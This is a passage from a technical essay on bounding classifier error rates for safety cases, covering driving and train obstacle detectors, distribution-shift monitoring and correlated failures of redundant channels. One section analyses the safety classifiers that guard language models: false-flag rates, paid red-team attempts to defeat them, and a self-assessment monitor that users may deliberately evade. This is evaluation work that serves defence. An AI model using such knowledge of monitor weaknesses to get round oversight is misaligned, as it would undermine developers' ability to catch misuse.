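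- It accepts and gets wrong at most 0.12 percent of inputs.

Each bound has 95 percent confidence on its own.

Both rates depend on the mix of inputs. If the 200 rejections consist of 90 images from clear days, 30 from rain by day and 80 from rain at night, the classifier rejects 80 percent of rainy-night images. In the rainier region, its overall rejection rate would rise from 2 to about 9 percent. A car that slows down at every rejection might be acceptable in the old region but endanger the traffic behind it in the new one.

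Counting accepted errors directly also gives a tighter bound than the method of Kläs and colleagues, which combines two separate rates. In their example, the classifier misses about 200 of 100,000 stop signs, and the rejector catches 85 of these misses. They combine an upper bound on the miss rate with a lower bound on the share of misses caught, each at 99.99 percent confidence, to limit the rate of uncaught misses to about 0.18 percent. The exact bound for the 115 uncaught misses is about 0.16 percent, and it relies on only one bound that can fail with probability δ, instead of two.

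### Monitoring after release

Labels for images from a car in service usually arrive late or not at all, so engineers look for changes in the inputs. *SafeML* (Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues, 2020) proposes a monitor based on statistical distance. During training, the monitor stores the distribution of each input feature within each class. In operation, it collects a buffer of new inputs and measures how far their distribution is from the stored one. One measure it can use, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, is the largest gap between the two cumulative distribution curves. The system carries on if the distance is small, but switches to another method or prompts a person to take over if it is large.

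Aslansefat and colleagues also convert the distance into an estimate of accuracy, but the estimate can be far too high for a poor classifier. They tried six measures on XOR, an artificial problem whose two classes no straight line can separate. For four classifiers that got at least 97 percent of instances right in every round of the test, five of the measures were off by at most 9 percentage points. The fifth classifier was linear and got only 51 percent right in its worst round, yet the same five measures gave estimates between 76 and 99 percent. The estimates were therefore furthest off for the least accurate classifier, where a warning was most needed. Because the test was ordinary cross-validation, this suggests that a small distance can accompany a high error rate even when the environment has not changed.

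A distance between input distributions cannot detect a change in the correct labels, because the images stay the same. Measures that compare one feature at a time can also miss changes in combinations, such as when fog and dawn are as frequent as before but coincide more often. Many large changes, such as the first sunny day after a month of rain, are harmless. The monitor is useful for deciding when to investigate, but it does not measure the error rate.

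A second approach uses the classifier's confidence scores. If the scores are calibrated, so that answers with a score of 99 percent are right 99 percent of the time, the average score estimates the accuracy without any labels. According to the National Academies committee, calibration takes comparatively little data, but the data must resemble deployment as closely as possible. If deployment conditions shift, the calibration data no longer resemble them, and the estimate becomes unreliable.

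Comparing two classifiers gives a firmer result, because whenever they disagree, at least one of them is wrong. If the two channels of the obstacle detector disagree on 1 percent of images, their error rates add up to at least 1 percent, so at least one channel is wrong on 0.5 percent or more. This holds for any distribution and needs no labels. But the comparison doesn't reveal errors that both channels make, such as missing the same trees in fog, so it gives only a lower limit on the error rate, and a safety case needs an upper one.

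An upper bound still requires labelled samples from deployment. Suppose the manufacturer labels 3,000 random images each month and investigates if the classifier gets 12 or more wrong. At the original error rate of 0.185 percent, it would investigate in about 1 percent of months, by chance. If the rate rose to 0.62 percent, it would investigate in 96 percent of months. With only 300 images a month, the expected number of errors would be 0.6 at the original rate and 1.9 at the higher rate, too few to tell the two rates apart reliably.

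The manufacturer can detect a change in how often each situation occurs without labelling any images. Of the same 300 images, about 3 would be taken on rainy nights before the change and 30 after it, and a clock and a rain sensor are enough to count them. The manufacturer can then reweight the old test results to match the new frequencies. It still needs some labelled images to find out whether the error rate within each situation has changed.

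### Inputs chosen by an opponent

All these repairs assume that nobody chooses inputs to exploit the classifier's weaknesses. An attacker who wants a car to miss a stop sign can try out stickers until the classifier gets the sign wrong. This shifts the distribution onto inputs for which e(x) equals 1. Even if a classifier gets only one ordinary input in a million wrong, its error rate under attack can still be 100 percent, because the attacker needs only one such input and can use it repeatedly. No worst-case factor c helps, because nothing limits how much more frequent that input may become.

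Testers can instead limit the test to specified attacks, such as small changes to an image's pixels, and count how often the classifier still answers correctly. The National Academies committee reports that on RobustBench, an established benchmark of this kind, researchers have not got much beyond 70 percent correct answers. That figure applies only to the attacks in the benchmark, so an opponent using other methods could cause more errors.

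### Classifiers that guard language models

Developers of large language models use classifiers to find conversations in which a user seeks help with something dangerous, such as making chemical weapons. Most users are harmless but some are determined opponents, so a single error rate cannot describe both groups. Anthropic, which develops the language model Claude, has published several figures for its safeguards, with different denominators.

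| Safeguard | Inputs | Rate | Share of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers of 2025 | Ordinary traffic | 0.38% refused | All queries |
| Classifiers of 2025 | Chemistry questions (MMLU) | 1.50% flagged | Harmless questions |
| Classifiers of 2025 | Harder chemistry questions (GPQA) | 26.05% flagged | Harmless questions |
| Classifiers of January 2026 | Ordinary traffic | 0.05% flagged | All queries |
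| Safeguards of Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Ordinary traffic | Under 5% (forecast) | Sessions |

The 0.05 percent comes from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) and is the share of queries the classifiers flagged during a month-long shadow deployment on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a shadow deployment, the verdicts have no effect on users. Nobody labelled the traffic, so some of the flags may have been correct, and at most 0.05 percent of queries were false alarms. The flag rate does not measure misses. If one query in 10,000 were harmful and the classifiers missed every one, they could still flag 0.05 percent of the traffic.

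Thresholds set on test data also produced different refusal rates on real traffic. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of two earlier systems so that each would refuse 0.1 percent of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection. On real traffic, one refused 0.073 percent and the other 0.038 percent. Both rates were lower than planned, but by different factors, so a developer cannot estimate the next system's rate on real traffic by multiplying its WildChat rate by a fixed ratio.

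The chemistry results from *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues, 2025) show that an average can conceal large differences between kinds of question. The false positive rate on the harder questions was 17 times that on the easier ones. If one query in 1,000 resembled the harder questions, they would add only 0.026 percentage points to the overall rate, but a chemist who regularly asks such questions would have a quarter of them flagged. Larger classifiers generally did better on the harder questions.

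According to ilsoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5*, users reported many false positives within hours of that model's release. One of these users was an immunologist who had used standard cancer terminology. The reports do not contradict the forecast of under 5 percent, because nobody has compared their number with the number of sessions. A rate of 5 percent of sessions is also not necessarily worse than 0.1 percent of queries. If each query independently has a 0.1 percent chance of being flagged, a session of 50 queries has a 4.9 percent chance of at least one flag.

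The rarer harmful messages are, the less reviewers can rely on a flag. *SITO* (2026), an outside test of a commercial text-safety classifier, calculates that if 1 percent of messages are harmful, only 18 to 36 percent of flags are correct in the three categories where the classifier made false flags. In three other categories, the classifier flagged none of the 115 to 118 harmless English messages, but this result is still consistent with a false positive rate of 3.2 percent, at which only one flag in five would be correct. The harmless messages were written to resemble harmful ones, so ordinary traffic should produce fewer false flags, though a platform where people mostly discuss money or dating may produce more. *SITO* concludes that a platform can determine its rate of false flags only from its own traffic.

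The same test also shows how easily a difference caused by the choice of cases can be mistaken for a shift. The false positive rate was 4.3 percent on original Ukrainian text and 1.3 percent on English. The language itself is probably not the cause, because all the Ukrainian false positives were on harmless messages that differed from harmful ones by minimal edits, and the rate was 0.8 percent on Ukrainian translations of the English cases.

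*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method in which Claude assesses each conversation after responding. On Claude Fable 5, the method flags 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1 percent. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful and the method caught 78 percent of those, only about 7 percent of its flags would be correct. That may be acceptable because the flags lead to further review and do not block anyone. The 78 percent figure is more uncertain because it is measured against another classifier, which may miss the same harmful conversations. According to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, Anthropic acknowledges that the method may miss harmful activity, especially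 when users deliberately try to get around it.

Developers study deliberate attempts to defeat a classifier by paying people to make them. Cunningham and colleagues recorded one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the system of January 2026. This result does not justify calculating an upper bound as if it were one error in 198,000 independent instances, because the testers learned from each attempt, other people might search more skilfully, and anyone who finds a weakness can exploit it until the developer fixes it. The count is evidence of how much effort these testers needed, and developers can use it to judge whether a new system is harder to defeat than the last one.

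## From classifier error to the hazard rate of a system

To compare a classifier's error rate with a safety target, engineers have to convert errors per image into hazards per hour. Kaindl and Kramer point out that they must also allow for failures of the computer that runs the classifier, but give no numerical example. Two studies from the University of Bremen give one for the obstacle detector on driverless freight trains. Gleirscher and colleagues calculate the detector's hazard rate, and Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023), in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, add a statistical test for the classifier.

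### Errors per obstacle and hazards per hour

The conversion starts from the demand rate, which is how often a situation arises in which the safety function has to act. For the obstacle detector, each obstacle on the track is one demand. If p is the probability that the classifier misses an obstacle, and r is the probability that no other part of the system catches the miss, then

hazards per hour = demands per hour · p · r.

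The table uses the Bremen rate of two demands in 24 hours and two channels that fail independently, each with an error probability of 4 percent. The share in the last row is invented.

| Step | Factor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacles on the track | 2 obstacles / 24 hours | 0.083 obstacles per hour |
| Missed by one channel | 0.04 misses per obstacle | 0.0033 misses per hour |
| Missed by the other channel too | 0.04 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ hazards per hour |
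| Someone is hurt | 0.1 accidents per hazard | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ accidents per hour |

The hazard rate in the third row is about 1,300 times the target of 10⁻⁷ per hour. Engineers have to compare the target with this hazard rate because the target already accounts for how few people a freight train collision endangers. Comparing it with the accident rate in the fourth row would count the milder consequences twice.

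The demand rate matters as much as the classifier's error rate. If the system met twenty obstacles a day instead of two, every result in the table would be ten times higher, and testing the classifier would not reveal this.

The table also treats each obstacle as a single decision, although a camera that takes ten images a second photographs the same obstacle many times. Suppose the train brakes if the detector finds the obstacle in at least six of twelve images, the rule in Pai's aircraft example. If the detector misses the obstacle in 4 percent of images, independently, the train fails to brake in about one in 9 million encounters. If it instead misses 4 percent of obstacles in every image and finds the rest in every image, the train fails to brake in one in 25 encounters. Testers therefore need to measure the miss rate per encounter, counting only detections made while the train can still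 stop before the obstacle. A train that decelerates at 0.7 metres per second squared needs almost 800 metres to stop from 120 km/h, so a detection at 300 metres is too late.

### Three modules with two channels each

Each module in the Bremen design has two channels, one using a neural network and the other using image processing without machine learning. The channels could also use two differently trained networks. The module reports an obstacle as soon as either channel does. Three modules run side by side, and the train brakes unless all three report a clear track. The system therefore misses an obstacle only if all six channels miss it.

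Gleirscher and colleagues describe each decision of a module as a Markov chain, a model that moves from one state to the next with given probabilities. An obstacle or a degraded image enters, each channel records and interprets it, and a voter combines the answers. A program then adds up the probabilities of all paths that end in a miss without a warning. The two classifiers' error probabilities remain variables, so engineers can insert measured values later. The result for one module is almost exactly the product of the two error probabilities, because faults in sensors and the voter hardly contribute. With 4 percent for each channel, the module misses 0.16 percent of obstacles, and three modules give

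2/24 · 0.0016³ = 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ hazards per hour.

This is about 290 times below the target. The table applies the same calculation to other arrangements and shows how large each channel's error could be.

| Arrangement | Hazards per hour with 4% errors | Largest channel error that meets 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 3.3 × 10⁻³ | 0.00012% |
| One module | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.11% |
| Two modules, either can stop the train | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.3% |
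| Three modules, majority vote | 6.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.5% |
| Three modules, any can stop the train | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 10% |

For one module, Gleirscher and colleagues print 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, about half the value in the table. Peleska and colleagues give 1.3 × 10⁻⁴, the value the formula yields. The difference does not affect the conclusion.

The design achieves its low miss rate by accepting more false alarms. The sample calculation by Peleska and colleagues assumes a false alarm on 4 percent of clear images. If the six channels raise false alarms independently, at least one does so on 22 percent of clear images. At ten images a second, the train would brake after about half a second. Peleska and colleagues suggest a majority vote among the modules once the classifiers have improved. At the same 4 percent, a majority would still report an obstacle on 1.7 percent of clear images, or about once every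 six seconds. The system would need to ignore brief alarms, which can also make it ignore a real obstacle.

### Grouping images by the network's internal behaviour

Peleska and colleagues first consider the ordinary test, in which testers count the network's errors on random images. They want a margin of error of 0.1 percentage points at 99.9 percent confidence, which takes 367,702 images if the error rate is about 4 percent. The hazard calculation does not require such a narrow margin. If a network misses 3 percent of obstacles, a test with about 7,000 obstacle images has a 90 percent chance of showing, at 99.9 percent confidence, that the miss rate is below 4 percent.

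They object that testers cannot justify treating the images as independent, because a network may distinguish images in ways that people do not. Testers also cannot show that the images exercise all relevant neurons. This objection is right if testers hand-pick obstacles that look different to them. But if testers draw encounters at random from the place of use, independence depends on how they draw them, and the exact binomial bound holds whatever happens inside the network.

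Their alternative groups images by the network's behaviour. Each image is a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value. Two images belong to the same class if a chain of straight lines connects them and the network gives the same answer at every point on it. Images in which the network misses an obstacle form separate classes. Peleska and colleagues tried this grouping on a network that reads handwritten digits, and they propose the following test for obstacle detectors.

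1. Testers use the training and validation images to list the classes and estimate how often each occurs.
2. They draw batches of random test images, each large enough to contain at least one image from every listed class. If a batch lacks a class, they regroup the images into larger batches.
3. They calculate the share of missed obstacles in each batch. From the mean m and standard deviation s of these shares over w batches, they get the upper limit m + t · s/√w. The factor t comes from Student's t-distribution and allows for the uncertainty in s.
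4. They estimate how likely it is that an image belongs to a class missing from the list.

No public collection of railway obstacles existed in 2023, so Peleska and colleagues invented the class probabilities for their sample calculation. They assume ten types of obstacle, at most two of them at once, which gives 55 combinations. Three classes for each combination give 165 classes of missed obstacles and 165 of false alarms. Each group makes up 2 percent of all images, so a single class has a probability of about 0.012 percent. On average, it takes 52,617 random images to see every class at least once. Batches of 90,000 were large enough in all their simulations.

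Five batches contain 450,000 images. With a mean of 0.020, a standard deviation of 0.00025 and t = 7.173, Peleska and colleagues report an upper limit of 0.0209 at 99.9 percent confidence. The printed values actually give 0.0208. The standard deviation is also surprisingly low, since for 90,000 independent images it should be about

√(0.02 · 0.98 / 90,000) = 0.00047.

Five batches produce a standard deviation of 0.00025 or less about one time in nine, so the low value may be due to chance. A standard deviation of 0.00047 would give an upper limit of 0.0215. The exact binomial bound for 9,000 misses in 450,000 images is 0.02065, which is lower than the limit from either standard deviation because it does not require estimating a standard deviation from only five numbers.

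Batches could be worth this loss if each came from a different journey, because the variation between batches would then reflect the dependence between images from the same journey. But the proposed test removes this advantage by drawing images at random and regrouping them freely.

The 2 percent is also a share of all images, only half of which show an obstacle, so the network misses 4 percent of obstacles. The exact upper bound on this rate is 4.13 percent. Putting this bound into the formula for three modules gives 4.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ hazards per hour. Using 0.0209 instead would give a hazard rate about 60 times too low.

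To account for classes not yet seen, Peleska and colleagues simulate a class that is missing from the list. When its probability was 10⁻⁴ per image, every batch contained it. At 10⁻⁵, one of the five batches did not, and they conclude that an undetected class can have at most this probability. But a class remains undetected only if none of the 450,000 images contains it, and a class with a probability of 10⁻⁵ would remain undetected in 1.1 percent of tests. At 99.9 percent confidence, the upper limit is therefore 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. If the testers fix the list before they draw the images, this limit applies to the combined probability of all unlisted classes.

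Peleska and colleagues add the probability of an unseen class to the miss rate, cautiously assuming that the network misses every image in such a class. This is unnecessary when the test images are random, because the binomial bound already covers images from unlisted classes. The listed classes affect the bound only through the size of the batches, but grouping images by class may still help developers find out which kinds of obstacle the network misses.

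### Why redundant channels fail together

The figure of 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ comes from multiplying six error probabilities, which is correct only if the channels miss obstacles independently. The driving example shows how this assumption can fail. Suppose a car has two cameras whose separate classifiers both have the error rates used so far and fail independently within each situation. The table also shows an invented thermal camera, which has the same average error rate but does worst on clear days, when the sun has warmed both the road and the obstacles.

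| Situation | Share of inputs | Error rate, each camera | Both cameras wrong, per million inputs | Error rate, thermal camera | Camera and thermal camera wrong, per million inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 90% | 0.1% | 0.9 | 0.2% | 1.8 |
| Rain by day | 9% | 0.5% | 2.3 | 0.05% | 0.2 |
| Rain at night | 1% | 5% | 25.0 | 0.05% | 0.3 |
| All inputs | 100% | 0.185% | 28.2 | 0.185% | 2.3 |

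Squaring the average error rate of 0.185 percent gives 3.4 joint errors per million inputs. The two ordinary cameras make 28.2, about eight times as many, and 89 percent of these happen in rain at night. The cameras fail together because the same conditions make both more likely to err, even though neither influences the other.

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee described this effect in 1985 for programs that separate teams write to the same specification. Let θ(x) be the probability that a program developed in this way fails on input x. Two such programs fail together with probability

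average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The variance is zero only if all inputs are equally difficult. Otherwise, joint failures are more frequent than independence predicts, however carefully the teams are kept apart. Images of rainy nights also vary in difficulty, so two similar cameras would probably fail together even more often than the table suggests.

In 1989, Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model to programs developed by different methods. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and the covariance of the two functions replaces the variance. The covariance can be negative, as it is for the camera and the thermal camera, which fail together less often than independent channels would. A safety case therefore depends more on whether channels have different weaknesses than on whether different teams built them.

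The effect grows with the number of channels. Suppose 10 percent of obstacles on the railway appear in light mist, and each channel misses 31 percent of those and 1 percent of the rest. Each channel's average miss rate is still 4 percent. Even if the six channels are independent within each condition, the hazard rate is 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is 74 times the target and more than 20,000 times the calculated value.

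Errors in the tests can also affect all channels at once. Peleska and colleagues set α, the permitted chance that a bound is too low, to 0.1 percent, and argue that engineers could add this to the error probability and still meet the target. That is reasonable if errors in the channels' bounds are independent, but the same labellers may have overlooked the same obstacles in mist in every channel's test. If an assessor sees a 0.1 percent chance that this has happened and that all six channels then miss the same one in ten obstacles, this possibility alone contributes an average of 8 × 10⁻⁶ hazards per hour.

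### Testing for independence

The railway standard EN 50129 accepts redundancy as a fail-safe measure only against random hardware faults. A classifier's errors are systematic, since the same image always produces the same answer. Gleirscher and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on ANSI/UL 4600, a newer standard for autonomous systems. They also propose a test of whether the channels are independent. For every test image, testers determine which pixels were essential to each channel's answer. They then use a χ² test to check whether the two sets of pixels are statistically related. If they are, developers have to retrain the network or change its structure.

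This test does not measure whether the channels' errors coincide. One channel may recognise a fallen tree by its outline and the other by its texture, yet both can fail to detect it in mist, which blurs outline and texture. The test could also reject a very good pair, because two good channels should both rely on the pixels that show the obstacle. Finding no dependence with a χ² test does not prove independence, especially if the sample is small.

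Gleirscher and colleagues expect at least one channel to detect severe weather, because images taken in thick fog have no recognizable shapes and those taken in snow or sandstorms resemble white noise. Light mist and dusk are harder cases, because the images still look normal but obstacles are less visible.

Experiments with conventional programs give little support for assuming that failures are independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts how John Knight and Nancy Leveson compared programs that different people had written to one specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents, using 23 language models, and also found that many failures coincided. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also reports that the errors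 of language models become more similar as the models become more capable.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) measures joint errors. When models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent, so all 15 were wrong on 1.6 percent, though some of these errors may be due to mistakes in the answer key. If errors were independent, with the best model wrong on 9.5 percent of questions and each of the others wrong on half, all 15 would be wrong on only about 6 questions in a million. The 98.4 percent corresponds to a detector that reacts when any one model raises an alarm. Even with this rule, adding 14 models to the best one reduced failures only sixfold, from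 9.5 to 1.6 percent.

These results concern law questions, and an obstacle detector with one conventional channel should be more diverse. But image classifiers also share many errors. If the ImageNet classifiers that Mania and colleagues compared were about equally accurate, their figures imply that two classifiers were both wrong on about 18 percent of images, compared with 6.5 percent if their errors were independent. When one was wrong, the other was also wrong about 70 percent of the time. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) calls for more systematic research into such correlations and their consequences.

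Testers can avoid assuming that a module's two channels fail independently by running both on the same labelled obstacles and counting those that both miss. The exact binomial bound then applies to the joint misses, whatever their cause. Half of the 450,000 images in the Bremen test plan show an obstacle. If these came from 225,000 independent encounters, two independent channels that each miss 4 percent of obstacles would both miss about 360. A count of several thousand would mean that the channels do not fail independently.

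The same test supports a weaker claim for all six channels together. If at least one channel detects each of the 225,000 obstacles, the joint miss probability is at most 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ at 95 percent confidence, and the hazard rate is at most 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, eleven times the target. To show by counting misses alone that the system meets the target, testers would need about 2.5 million obstacles. A single train that meets two a day would take about 3,400 years to encounter that many.

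Gleirscher and colleagues suggest adding radar or laser scanners, which could close the gap. A radar would be enough if it detected at least 91 percent of the obstacles that all the cameras miss. An error-free test contains no such obstacles, so it can't be used to estimate that percentage. A detection rate measured in clear weather could be misleading, because the cameras will probably miss obstacles mostly in mist or darkness. The testers would have to place obstacles on the track in those conditions and measure how many the radar detects.
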